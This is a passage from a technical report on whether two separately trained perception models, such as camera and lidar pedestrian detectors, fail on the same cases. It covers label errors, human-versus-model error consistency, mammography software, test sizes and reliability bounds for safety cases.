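With 101 similar examples, reducing the label error rate from 60% to 40% cuts θ from 0.98 to 0.02. Reducing it from 90% to 60% barely lowers θ, because most labels are still wrong. A second labelling process therefore needs to label most examples correctly where the first labels most of them incorrectly, which a lower average error rate doesn't guarantee.

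| What differs | Label errors it could change | Label errors it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators | Habits and gaps in knowledge peculiar to one group | Mistakes in the guideline, and objects that nobody can make out |
| The guideline or the classes | Objects that one guideline excludes or doesn't mention | Objects that annotators overlook under either guideline |
| The view of the scene | Objects that are hidden or unclear in the image itself | Objects that are hidden in both views |
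| The source of the answer, such as a biopsy instead of an opinion | Mistakes that most experts make | Cases that nobody measures, and errors in the measurement |

The easiest change is to use new annotators. This helps if the first group had an unusual habit, such as ignoring people in parked cars, but the new group will repeat the habit if the guideline requires it.

Using broader classes can remove some labelling errors. Wei and colleagues asked the workers to choose one of 20 broad groups for each CIFAR-100 photograph and then one of the 100 specific classes. The specific label was wrong for 40.2% of photographs, but the broad one for only 25.6%. Similarly, if a guideline put all people in a single class, mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian would no longer make the label wrong, but failing to notice a person would still be an error.

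A different view can reveal such people. If a child steps out from behind a van, an annotator who has watched the later frames can go back and draw a box around the arm that was visible earlier. Lidar can also reveal someone standing in a dark doorway. Unlike a second sensor on the car, these labels give the detector no additional information on the road, so they help only if the camera image contains some trace of the person.

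### Do people and models find the same images hard?

If annotators and networks fail on the same images, wrong labels may have misled the networks, or the images may be too poor for either to label correctly. Better labels would help only in the first case.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared people with networks using error consistency, which is zero for independent failures and one for identical ones. On images with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, the average consistency was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and the network ResNet-50. Consistency between different networks was much higher, up to 0.793 on line drawings. The networks therefore shared weaknesses that people did not have. However, people saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so their mistakes may differ from those of annotators, who can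 take their time.

People can nevertheless recognise which images are hard for networks. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested 11 very different models on ImageNet. At least ten of the models were right on 46.0% of the photographs, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%. Shown one photograph of each kind, people correctly picked the one that was easier for networks 81.4% of the time. This is more encouraging than Kohli's finding that disagreement between people explained little of the dependence between language models. But the task used only extreme cases, and people may recognise that an image is hard for a network without getting it wrong themselves.

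Meding and colleagues also found that wrong labels in the test set accounted for only a small part of the "impossible" group. When they removed both extreme groups, the consistency between many pairs of models fell close to zero. Much of the dependence between models therefore came from images that nearly all of them got right or nearly all got wrong.

The overlap with human difficulty may grow as models improve. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, about 51 for each. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared these judgments with the errors of networks at different stages of training. As the networks became more accurate, the photographs they still got wrong tended to be ones people were less sure about. Wrong training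 labels are an unlikely explanation, since the networks learned from CIFAR-10's original labels, which Wei and colleagues treat as correct. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and some are probably too unclear for anyone to identify.

Peterson and colleagues also trained networks on the full spread of human answers for each photograph instead of a single label. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary test photographs and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar ones. Two labelling processes can therefore also differ in whether they keep annotators' disagreements, although these averages don't show whether the two kinds of network failed on different photographs.

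More recent models have narrowed the gap between people and networks on some tasks. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with heavily altered images, found error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how people and models group visual elements.

| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 0.470 |
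| CLIP-B/32 | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.2% | 0.218 |

GPT-5's errors resembled people's almost as much as people's errors resembled one another's. ViT-B/16 had similar accuracy but made quite different errors. But in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that on distorted photographs, no model's errors were nearly as consistent with people's as people's errors were with one another's.

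When a model is nearly perfect, low error consistency with people may mean only that the model makes very few errors. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people necessarily approaches zero as its accuracy approaches 100%.

### Readers and software in mammography

Breast screening gives a direct measurement of how often people and software fail together. An expert, called a *reader*, examines an X-ray image for signs of cancer, and software marks areas that deserve attention. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gave the reader and the software separate difficulty functions. If the two search the image separately, the Littlewood–Miller formula gives the probability that both miss a cancer.

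*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) analyses a trial with 50 readers and 60 cancers. Without help from the software, readers made the wrong decision 24.7% of the time. They were wrong on 14.0% of decisions about cancers the software had marked correctly, and on 57.1% of decisions about cancers it had missed. The software had missed about a quarter of the cancers, so both failed in 14.3% of cases, compared with 6.2% if they had failed independently. These figures give a correlation of 0.43, similar to the 0.40 between the camera and lidar detectors.

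With the software, readers' error rate fell from 24.7% to 24.2%, which was not a statistically significant change. It would have fallen to 14.3% if they had acted on every correct mark the software made and otherwise kept their original decisions. Readers sometimes dismissed correct marks, and sometimes missed cancers they had found without the software.

In follow-up studies, one group of readers saw the software's marks and another saw the same images without them. For cancers with no marks at all, the first group was wrong 67% of the time and the second 46%. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. The software's failures had become a common influence on the readers who saw its marks.

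Strigini and colleagues had allowed for this with a second model. Let *t*(*x*) be the increase in the reader's probability of failure when the software fails on case *x*. Then

P(reader fails) = E[P(reader fails on *X* | software succeeds) + θM(*X*) *t*(*X*)],

where θM is the software's difficulty function. In their invented example, a tenth of cancers are difficult. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on the easy cancers lowers the readers' failure rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because a software failure there raises a reader's chance of failing by just 4 percentage points. The same improvement on the difficult cancers lowers the rate to 17.1%, since the increase there is 50 points.

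The same model can describe labelling in which an existing detector proposes boxes and annotators correct them. This saves time, but if annotators trust the detector as the readers trusted the software, people the detector misses will tend to remain unlabelled. A developer who uses the first channel's detector to help label the second channel's data could then pass the first channel's failures on to the second.

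### An expert's opinion or a measured outcome

A biopsy can correct mistakes that most experts make. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) used 804 images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. An average of about 21 dermatologists judged each image, but their majority verdict disagreed with the biopsy on 277 images, or 34%. The lesions in this set were probably harder to judge than usual, because doctors had considered every one suspicious enough to biopsy.

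The researchers trained networks with the same architecture on either the majority verdicts or the biopsy results. They tested both kinds on 384 images.

| Training labels | Accuracy judged by the dermatologists' majority | Accuracy judged by biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

There are only two possible answers, so these accuracies are enough to work out where each kind of network failed. The majority was right on 65% of the test images. The next table shows a new calculation, with the biopsy taken as the truth.

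| Training labels | Failure rate where the majority was right | Failure rate where the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 20% | 65% |
| Biopsy | 21% | 37% |

Changing the labels changed which inputs were hard. It made a large difference where the dermatologists were mistaken and almost none where the two sources agreed.

When biopsies are available for both channels in this example, the best choice is to use them for both rather than use a different source for each, because the dermatologists' labels have no compensating strength. If all the images within each group were equally hard for a given kind of network, two networks trained on biopsies would both fail on 7.5% of images, compared with 11.0% for a mixed pair and 17.5% for two networks trained on the dermatologists' labels. The true figures are probably higher, since difficulty is likely to vary within each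 group.

Better labels do not always make such a difference. In *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained networks to find cancer in prostate scans. Some networks learned from radiologists' outlines of the cancer, and others from pathologists' outlines of cancer in the removed prostates. The radiologists' outlines covered about 68% of the volume of the pathologists' outlines, and 11% of patients had significant cancer but no radiologist's outline.

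The researchers scored how well each network ranked cancerous areas above healthy ones, with 1 as a perfect score. They used the pathologists' outlines as the reference. Training on pathologists' labels instead of radiologists' raised the average score from 0.87 to 0.90 for one architecture, from 0.84 to 0.87 for another and from 0.77 to 0.82 for a third. For the fourth, it fell from 0.88 to 0.86. These differences are small compared with the variation between the 40 patients. Perhaps they are small because many of the radiologists' omissions were scattered, so the networks could still learn from similar cancers that the radiologists had outlined.

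### When two guidelines define two tasks

Someone could object that models trained under different guidelines are performing different tasks, so disagreement between them is no longer evidence of failure. If one guideline counts scooter riders as pedestrians and the other doesn't, two detectors can disagree about a rider even though each follows its guideline correctly.

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) had eleven intensive-care consultants each rate the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. On 2,600 records from another hospital dataset, the average agreement between two models was only 0.255, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement. The consultants may have made mistakes or meant different things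 by "severe", and some of the disagreement may have come from training each model on only 60 examples.

The objection is right about disagreement, but we can still count failures if the system has its own requirement. If the car must brake for any person in its path, a detector that ignores the scooter rider has failed, even if its labelling guideline excluded such riders. The second guideline then gives useful diversity, because it makes θB low for demands on which θA is high. If it also labels mannequins as people, it will cause extra false alarms, which are also failures. Hekler and colleagues' networks were about equally good when judged by their own labels. We can say that one kind failed more often only because we can judge both against the biopsy.

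Such a standard is much harder to find for the intensive-care ratings. The researchers compared the models' ratings with whether patients died or left intensive care alive within the next hour, but a patient rated A may stay longer for other reasons. If nobody can say which rating is correct, the probability that two models both fail has no clear meaning.

Even where there is a clear standard, an important number may be missing. Hekler and colleagues, Bhattacharya and colleagues, and Sylolypavan and colleagues compare models by accuracy or agreement, which does not establish how often two models trained on different labels fail on the same case. For the skin images, one more figure would be enough. The disagreement identity gives

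P(both fail) = 31.0% − ½*d*,

where *d* is the share of images on which a dermatologist-trained and a biopsy-trained network give different answers. If *d* is 43%, the two fail together about as often as independent networks would, and if it is 20%, they fail together more than twice as often.

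## How can the dependence be measured, and what may a safety case claim?

The labelling studies don't report how often two models fail on the same case, but a developer who has both models can count these shared failures. The count can describe either the average pair that two sourcing recipes would produce, which helps the developer choose recipes, or the actual pair that will go into the car, which is the pair a safety case is about.

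### Estimating difficulty by repetition

Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, write that the difficulty function for written programs will normally be impossible to estimate for real projects. It has been estimated for a simple exercise for which an archive held about 3,000 programs. The share of these programs that failed ranged from 10% on the easiest inputs to 23% on the hardest.

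Training a model again is much cheaper than hiring another team of programmers. Suppose a developer carries out the same recipe *N* times and tests all *N* models on the same demands, drawn from the demand profile. If *k* models fail on demand *x*, then *k*/*N* is an estimate of θ(*x*). Squaring it would overestimate θ(*x*)², because the square also pairs each model with itself. Counting only pairs of different models avoids this:

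estimate of θ(*x*)² = *k*(*k* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

If three of five models fail on a test demand, three of the ten possible pairs fail together, so the estimate of θ(*x*)² for that demand is 0.30, whereas squaring 3/5 gives 0.36. The average of the pairwise estimates over all test demands estimates E[θ(*X*)²], the pfd of the average pair from that recipe.

With two recipes, no model can be paired with itself, so the calculation is simpler:

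estimate of θA(*x*)θB(*x*) = (*k*A/*N*A) × (*k*B/*N*B).

Averaging this over the test demands gives the pfd of the average mixed pair. Subtracting the product of the two mean failure rates from that pfd gives an estimate of the covariance.

### What has to be repeated

A developer with only one dataset can't find out how often models with separate collections fail together by retraining with new seeds. In the earlier wheelchair example, 10% of the models from good collections and 50% of those from the others failed on a demand, so two models with separate collections both failed on it 9% of the time. A developer who keeps retraining on one collection will instead estimate 1% or 25%, depending on which kind of collection it is, and extra seeds will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 9%.

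Cutting one large collection into five parts doesn't remove the dependence. The parts contain different images but share the same filming routes, cameras and annotators, so an unlucky choice of any of these affects all five.

A true repetition redoes everything that a second supplier would redo under the same contract. A contract to "film in Lisbon in summer" fixes the city and the season but leaves the streets, days and annotators to chance, so each repetition needs new ones. This is expensive. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of drawing boxes on one image at €0.775 or more, at 2019 German wages. Labelling ten collections of 100,000 images each would therefore cost at least €775,000.

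Ten collections give 45 pairs of models, but not 45 independent results. Each model belongs to nine pairs, so one unusually bad collection affects all nine. The variance of the estimated pfd, leaving aside the error from testing on a limited number of demands, is

Var = 2[2(*N* − 2)*V*₁ + *V*₂] / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

Here *V*₂ is the variance of the pfd across pairs, and *V*₁ is the variance across models of a model's pfd averaged over its possible partners. When *N* is large, the variance of the estimate is close to 4*V*₁/*N*, so precision depends on the number of collections, not the much larger number of pairs. Two collections form only one pair, so the developer can't tell how different another pair would be. The developer can check the estimate's stability by leaving out each collection in turn, along with all its pairs, and seeing how much the estimate changes.

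The limited number of test demands adds to the uncertainty. If a pair fails together ten times in a test, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of joint failures runs from about 5 to 18.

### The average pair and the pair in hand

Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, considered how to predict the reliability of a specific pair rather than the average pair. Repetition also helps here, because it shows how much pairs vary. A developer who trains ten models from each of two recipes can count how many of the 100 mixed pairs meet the target.

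The variation in pfd between systems can matter more than the average, because a second version may mainly protect against an unusually bad system. In a hypothetical case from Littlewood and colleagues, adding a second version only halves the mean pfd, from 10⁻³ to 0.5 × 10⁻³, but it cuts the pfd that 99% of systems stay below from 10⁻² to 10⁻³.

Partial knowledge of θ can also limit the average. If θ never exceeds some maximum θmax, then θ(*x*)² is at most θmax × θ(*x*) on every demand, and Bishop and Strigini conclude that

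mean pfd of a pair ≤ θmax × mean pfd of one version.

If no demand causes more than a tenth of the models from a recipe to fail, adding a second model from that recipe removes at least 90% of the failures on average. This bound applies to any demand profile, so it would still hold in another city with the same kinds of demand in different proportions. However, a single pedestrian whom the camera cannot see has a difficulty of 1, meaning every model fails, and the bound then guarantees no reduction.

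Bishop and Strigini also use the ratio between the highest and lowest difficulty to bound how often the average pair fails together. For the 3,000 programs the ratio was 2.25, so the average pair could fail together at most 17% more often than independence predicts. The bound is this tight only because a tenth of the programs failed on even the easiest input. A good detector almost never fails on most demands, so the ratio would be too large for the bound to be useful.

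### How long must the test be?

None of these averages can replace a test of the finished pair. A pair with a pfd of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ᴺ chance of getting through *N* demands without a joint failure. To claim with 99% confidence that the pfd is no higher than *p*, the developer needs a test that a pair with a higher pfd would have at most a 1% chance of passing. This takes about 4.6/*p* demands if the test plan allows no joint failures, and about 6.6/*p* if it allows one.

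| Claimed pfd | Demands needed with no joint failure | Demands needed with one joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 66,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |

A pair that only just meets its target will almost certainly fail this test. With a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴, it has a 1% chance of getting through 46,000 demands without a failure. Even with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ the chance is only 63%, so a pair has to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass.

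Thirty consecutive frames of the same pedestrian count as one demand in this test, not thirty.

Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program corrected after a failure as a new one and counting only the tests it has passed since the correction. The case for this is even stronger for a trained model, because retraining it to fix one miss can change its output on any other input.

### Two channels at 10⁻³

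Suppose two detectors go through 100,000 demands together. Each fails on 100 of them, and the second fails on 10 of the 100 that defeat the first. The conditional failure rate is 0.1, and the pair's estimated pfd is

10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴.

The best estimate of the joint pfd is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the two pfds. With ten joint failures, the developer can claim with 99% confidence only that the joint pfd is below 2 × 10⁻⁴.

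Gottschalk and colleagues show how little correlation is enough to spoil the multiplication. If two channels both have a small pfd *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*².

When the correlation ρ between two channels' failures is larger than each channel's failure probability *p*, the correlation adds more to the probability that both fail than the product *p*² does. For two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻³, the correlation must be well below 0.001 before the product is a good approximation. A correlation of 0.01 raises the estimate of test images needed from 52.2 million, for two independent subsystems, to 36.9 billion.

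Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system. If the true correlation is zero, the correlation measured on *N* demands typically differs from zero by about 1/√*N*. Showing with 99% confidence that the true correlation is below 0.001 requires 2.33/√*N* to be at most 0.001, so *N* has to be about 5.4 million. Testing the pair directly for a pfd of 10⁻⁶ takes 4.6 million demands. The 1/√*N* formula is only rough when failures are rare, but the conclusion is sound.

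Recording each channel's failures separately adds little to the evidence for the pair. Suppose each channel fails 46 times in 46,000 demands, but never on the same one. The absence of joint failures supports a pfd of 10⁻⁴ for the pair. The separate records show that the second channel handled all 46 demands on which the first failed, so with 99% confidence its failure rate on such demands is below 9.5%. Multiplying by the first channel's failure rate of 10⁻³ gives 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, only slightly below 10⁻⁴.

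*Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002) analyses such records with Bayesian inference. The assessor first states how likely each possible combination of pfds is (the *prior distribution*), then updates it with the test results. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that with one popular type of prior, the separate records make no difference. Other priors do give different answers, but the assessor has to justify the choice.

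For trained models, repeating the data collection gives evidence about how pfds vary from pair to pair, so the prior could rest partly on measurements instead of expert opinion. However, ten repetitions would reveal little about unusually bad pairs if only one pair in a hundred is like that.

### Bounds from testing different scenes

An engineer can limit the pair's pfd without measuring joint failures at all. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*, divide the demands into groups and use each channel's failure rate within each group. A 1-out-of-2 system can't fail more often in any group than the better channel does there. If *w*ᵢ is the probability of group *i*, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two channels' failure rates within it, then

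pfd of the pair ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ × min(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ).

The claimed pfd should also not go below Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ, which is what the pfd would be if the channels failed independently within each group. Littlewood and colleagues expect failures within a group to be positively correlated, so they suggest that regulators use this sum as a *claim limit*.

The earlier example with clear days, night rain and occluded pedestrians shows how much the bounds can vary. Suppose a developer has one model from each recipe, and each model's failure rates happen to equal its recipe's averages.

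| | Models from A and B | Models from A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Pfd of the better model alone | 0.00665 | 0.00631 |
| Upper bound for the pair | 0.00485 | 0.00136 |
| Claim limit | 0.00141 | 0.0000189 |
| Product of the two pfds | 0.0000446 | 0.0000423 |

The upper bound for A and C is nearly five times better than the best single model and does not assume independence. The bound for A and B is only slightly better than the best single model, because both A and B often miss occluded pedestrians.

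This method lets the developer test the two channels on different days or even in different cars. It also makes rare scenes easier to test. To show with 99% confidence that C's model misses at most one occluded pedestrian in a thousand, the developer needs to test it on 4,600 such pedestrians without a miss. Only 1% of demands include an occluded pedestrian, so random driving would need about 460,000 demands to supply that many, but the developer can look for these scenes deliberately.

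*Design Diversity* reports that for some operating profiles in the NASA experiment, the upper bound was lower than the product of the two versions' pfds, which is the value the independence assumption would give.

For this calculation, the engineer needs to know how common each kind of scene is, and the test scenes must be typical of their kind. If only the occluded pedestrians who are easiest to detect get filmed, the measured failure rates will be too low. These rates are also uncertain, so a safety case should use their upper confidence limits.

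### When the reference labels share the mistake

All these methods compare the models' outputs with reference labels. Wrong labels can make correct models appear to fail together, but they can also hide real joint failures. Suppose annotators overlook one pedestrian in a thousand, and both detectors, trained on similar annotators' labels, miss the same people. The pair's pfd is then at least 10⁻³. In 46,000 encounters the two detectors would miss about 46 people together, and the test would record none of them as failures.

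Adding more demands with the same kind of labels would make the false result look more certain. The developer needs a reference that is unlikely to share the detectors' mistakes, such as later video frames in which the person is fully visible, or a staged test with a dummy in a known position. But staged tests do not follow the demand profile, so they can expose a shared weakness without showing how often it would cause failures in operation.

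Another option is to check a random sample of the cases in which the labels and both detectors agree, but the same arithmetic applies. Showing with 99% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 of these cases contain a hidden failure requires carefully checking about 46,000 of them and finding no failures.

### When does a vote beat the best model?

For a majority vote among three models, the number of joint failures is enough to decide whether the vote is worthwhile. Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, writes the reliability of the vote as

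R = 1 − (α₁₂ + α₁₃ + α₂₃ − 2α₁₂₃),

where α₁₂ is the share of demands on which models 1 and 2 both fail, and α₁₂₃ is the share on which all three do. The last term is there because the other three count each triple failure three times.

Machida tested a neural network and two older kinds of learner, a random forest and a support vector machine, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They made 109, 293 and 296 errors respectively. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of the three would have been right on 99.85% of the images. But the vote was right on only 98.07%, which is worse than the neural network alone, at 98.91%.

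In the published figures, only the network failed on 20 images, and the vote corrected these errors. On 104 other images, the network was right, but the other two models were both wrong and outvoted it. A vote beats the best model exactly when it corrects more errors than it introduces, and here it introduced 84 more than it corrected. Chance could move this difference by roughly √(20 + 104), or 11 images, so it is very unlikely to explain the gap.

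The formula assumes that the voting mechanism never fails and that two wrong answers always make the system fail, even if they differ. All three models learned from the same 60,000 images, so the experiment does not test separately sourced data. A developer could apply the same count to models trained on such data.

Overall accuracy can also be a poor measure of a model's value in a pair. In Machida's second experiment, on Belgian traffic signs, one network made 247 errors while two others made 130 and 157, but it was the only one of the three to recognise all 45 stop signs. However, 45 successes only show with 99% confidence that the network misses fewer than about 10% of stop signs.

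### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has published a safety argument that depends on joint failures being rare. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar alone. The production vehicle combines the two systems. Each system has to detect everything relevant and build its own complete model of the surroundings, whereas many other designs merge the sensor data before building a model.

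Mobileye says that a merged design would need hundreds of millions of hours of driving data for validation, while its own channels need only tens of thousands. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* gives a smaller contrast, between millions of hours and tens of thousands. In its account of its safety methodology, Mobileye calculates the chance that the whole system misses a critical object by multiplying the two subsystems' chances of missing it.

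*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* requires only approximate independence, with joint errors at most *c* times as frequent as the product of the channels' separate error rates. The physical differences between cameras and radar make a moderate *c* plausible. Keeping the channels separate also avoids a merged model, where one error could affect both. Errors may also be brief. If each channel makes an error lasting a few seconds every 10,000 hours, two unrelated errors will seldom overlap even when they occur in the same hour, so multiplying the hourly rates would give a cautious estimate of the joint error rate.

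The deciding number is *c*, the second channel's failure rate when the first has failed, divided by its ordinary failure rate. A low *c* for weak detectors is little evidence that *c* will be low for good ones, because high failure rates limit how large *c* can be. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested had a *c* of about 1.8 for objects within 10 metres, but they missed more than 15% of those objects, so *c* could not have been greater than about 5. For two channels with a pfd of 10⁻³, *c* can be as high as 1,000, and in the worked case above it is 100.

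Mobileye would need records of drives on which both channels were running, with reference labels that depend on neither. If the camera channel fails once in 10,000 hours, a 50,000-hour test would produce about five camera failures. If the radar–lidar channel handles all five, Mobileye can be 99% confident only that it fails on less than 60% of the camera's failures. If the radar–lidar channel also fails once in 10,000 hours, the product rule holds only if it fails on 0.01% of the camera's failures.

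Mobileye also uses driver-assistance data from billions of miles to validate its perception software. These data could supply many more camera failures, but they would provide evidence about the pair only where the cars had recorded radar and lidar data too. Mobileye also assumes that correct labels are easy to obtain, because two people will agree on whether there is a car in front. This is reasonable for a car directly ahead, but less so for a child half hidden behind a van.

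Multiplying the primary system's pfd by the probability that its backup has a design fault is easier to defend than multiplying two pfds. *Design Diversity* describes the Sizewell B reactor, where a simple hard-wired system backs up the computerised one. If the backup is simple enough, it may have no design faults. The pair can fail because of a design fault only if the backup has one and the primary also fails. If the primary has a pfd of 10⁻³ and there is a one in 10,000 chance that the backup is faulty, the pair's pfd is at most 10⁻⁷. This still assumes that the primary's failure on a demand is independent of the existence of a fault in the backup. However, those two are less likely to have a common cause than two failures on the same demand. A trained detector can't serve as the backup in this argument, because nobody could plausibly claim that it never misses a pedestrian.

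### What standards ask for

Safety standards tend to require the developer to prove that diversity helps. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the 1992 civil aviation guidelines let a developer claim diversity as an alternative to some standard practices only if it demonstrates the specific benefit.

Part 9 of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 similarly allows two redundant elements to meet a safety requirement with less stringent development of each, provided they are sufficiently independent. It also requires developers to analyse what could make both fail. When the elements are trained models, that analysis should cover shared images, labelling instructions and pretrained backbones. But a list of shared causes doesn't show how often two detectors miss the same pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the road-vehicle standards to AI components. UL 4600 calls for a safety case covering the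 whole autonomous vehicle, so the developer also has to justify any reliance on a second trained channel.

Some industries limit claims for redundancy by setting the lowest pfd a developer may claim for the system, or the lowest probability that the second channel fails when the first has. Littlewood and colleagues call such limits rules of thumb that may lack a solid scientific basis, and note that there is little experience to support them for software. A lower limit of 0.1 on the conditional probability, for example, would still allow too strong a claim for the image classifiers trained on separate samples from one source, which shared about half of their failures.

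### From unsupported to defensible claims

Suppose a safety case concerns missed pedestrians in a system with two trained channels, each with a pfd of 10⁻³. Either channel alone can apply the brakes, so false alarms need a separate argument.

| Claim | How well supported is it? |
|---|---|
| The pair's pfd is 10⁻⁶ because the training data came from separate suppliers. | Unsupported. Separate suppliers can produce models with the same weaknesses. |
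| The pair's pfd is 10⁻⁶ because the channels had no joint failures in 10,000 demands. | Very weak. Each channel fails only about ten times in such a test. |
| The data sources differ in ways that should make joint failures less common. | Reasonable as a design decision, but it doesn't support any particular number. |
| Pairs made with these two recipes have an average pfd of 10⁻⁴, according to repeated data collections. | Good evidence for choosing the recipes, but not for accepting a particular pair. |
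| The pair's pfd is below the upper bound calculated from separate kinds of scene. | Defensible if the failure rates, scene frequencies and reference labels are sound. |
| The pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, because it passed 46,000 demands without a joint failure. | Defensible for this pair, as long as neither model changes and the test represents the environment and has sound reference labels. |

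If the car moves to a city with more rain, the developer can recalculate the bound from separate scenes using the new frequency of each kind of scene, provided the failure rate within each kind stays the same. The result from 46,000 demands cannot be adjusted this way, so the developer would need a new test.
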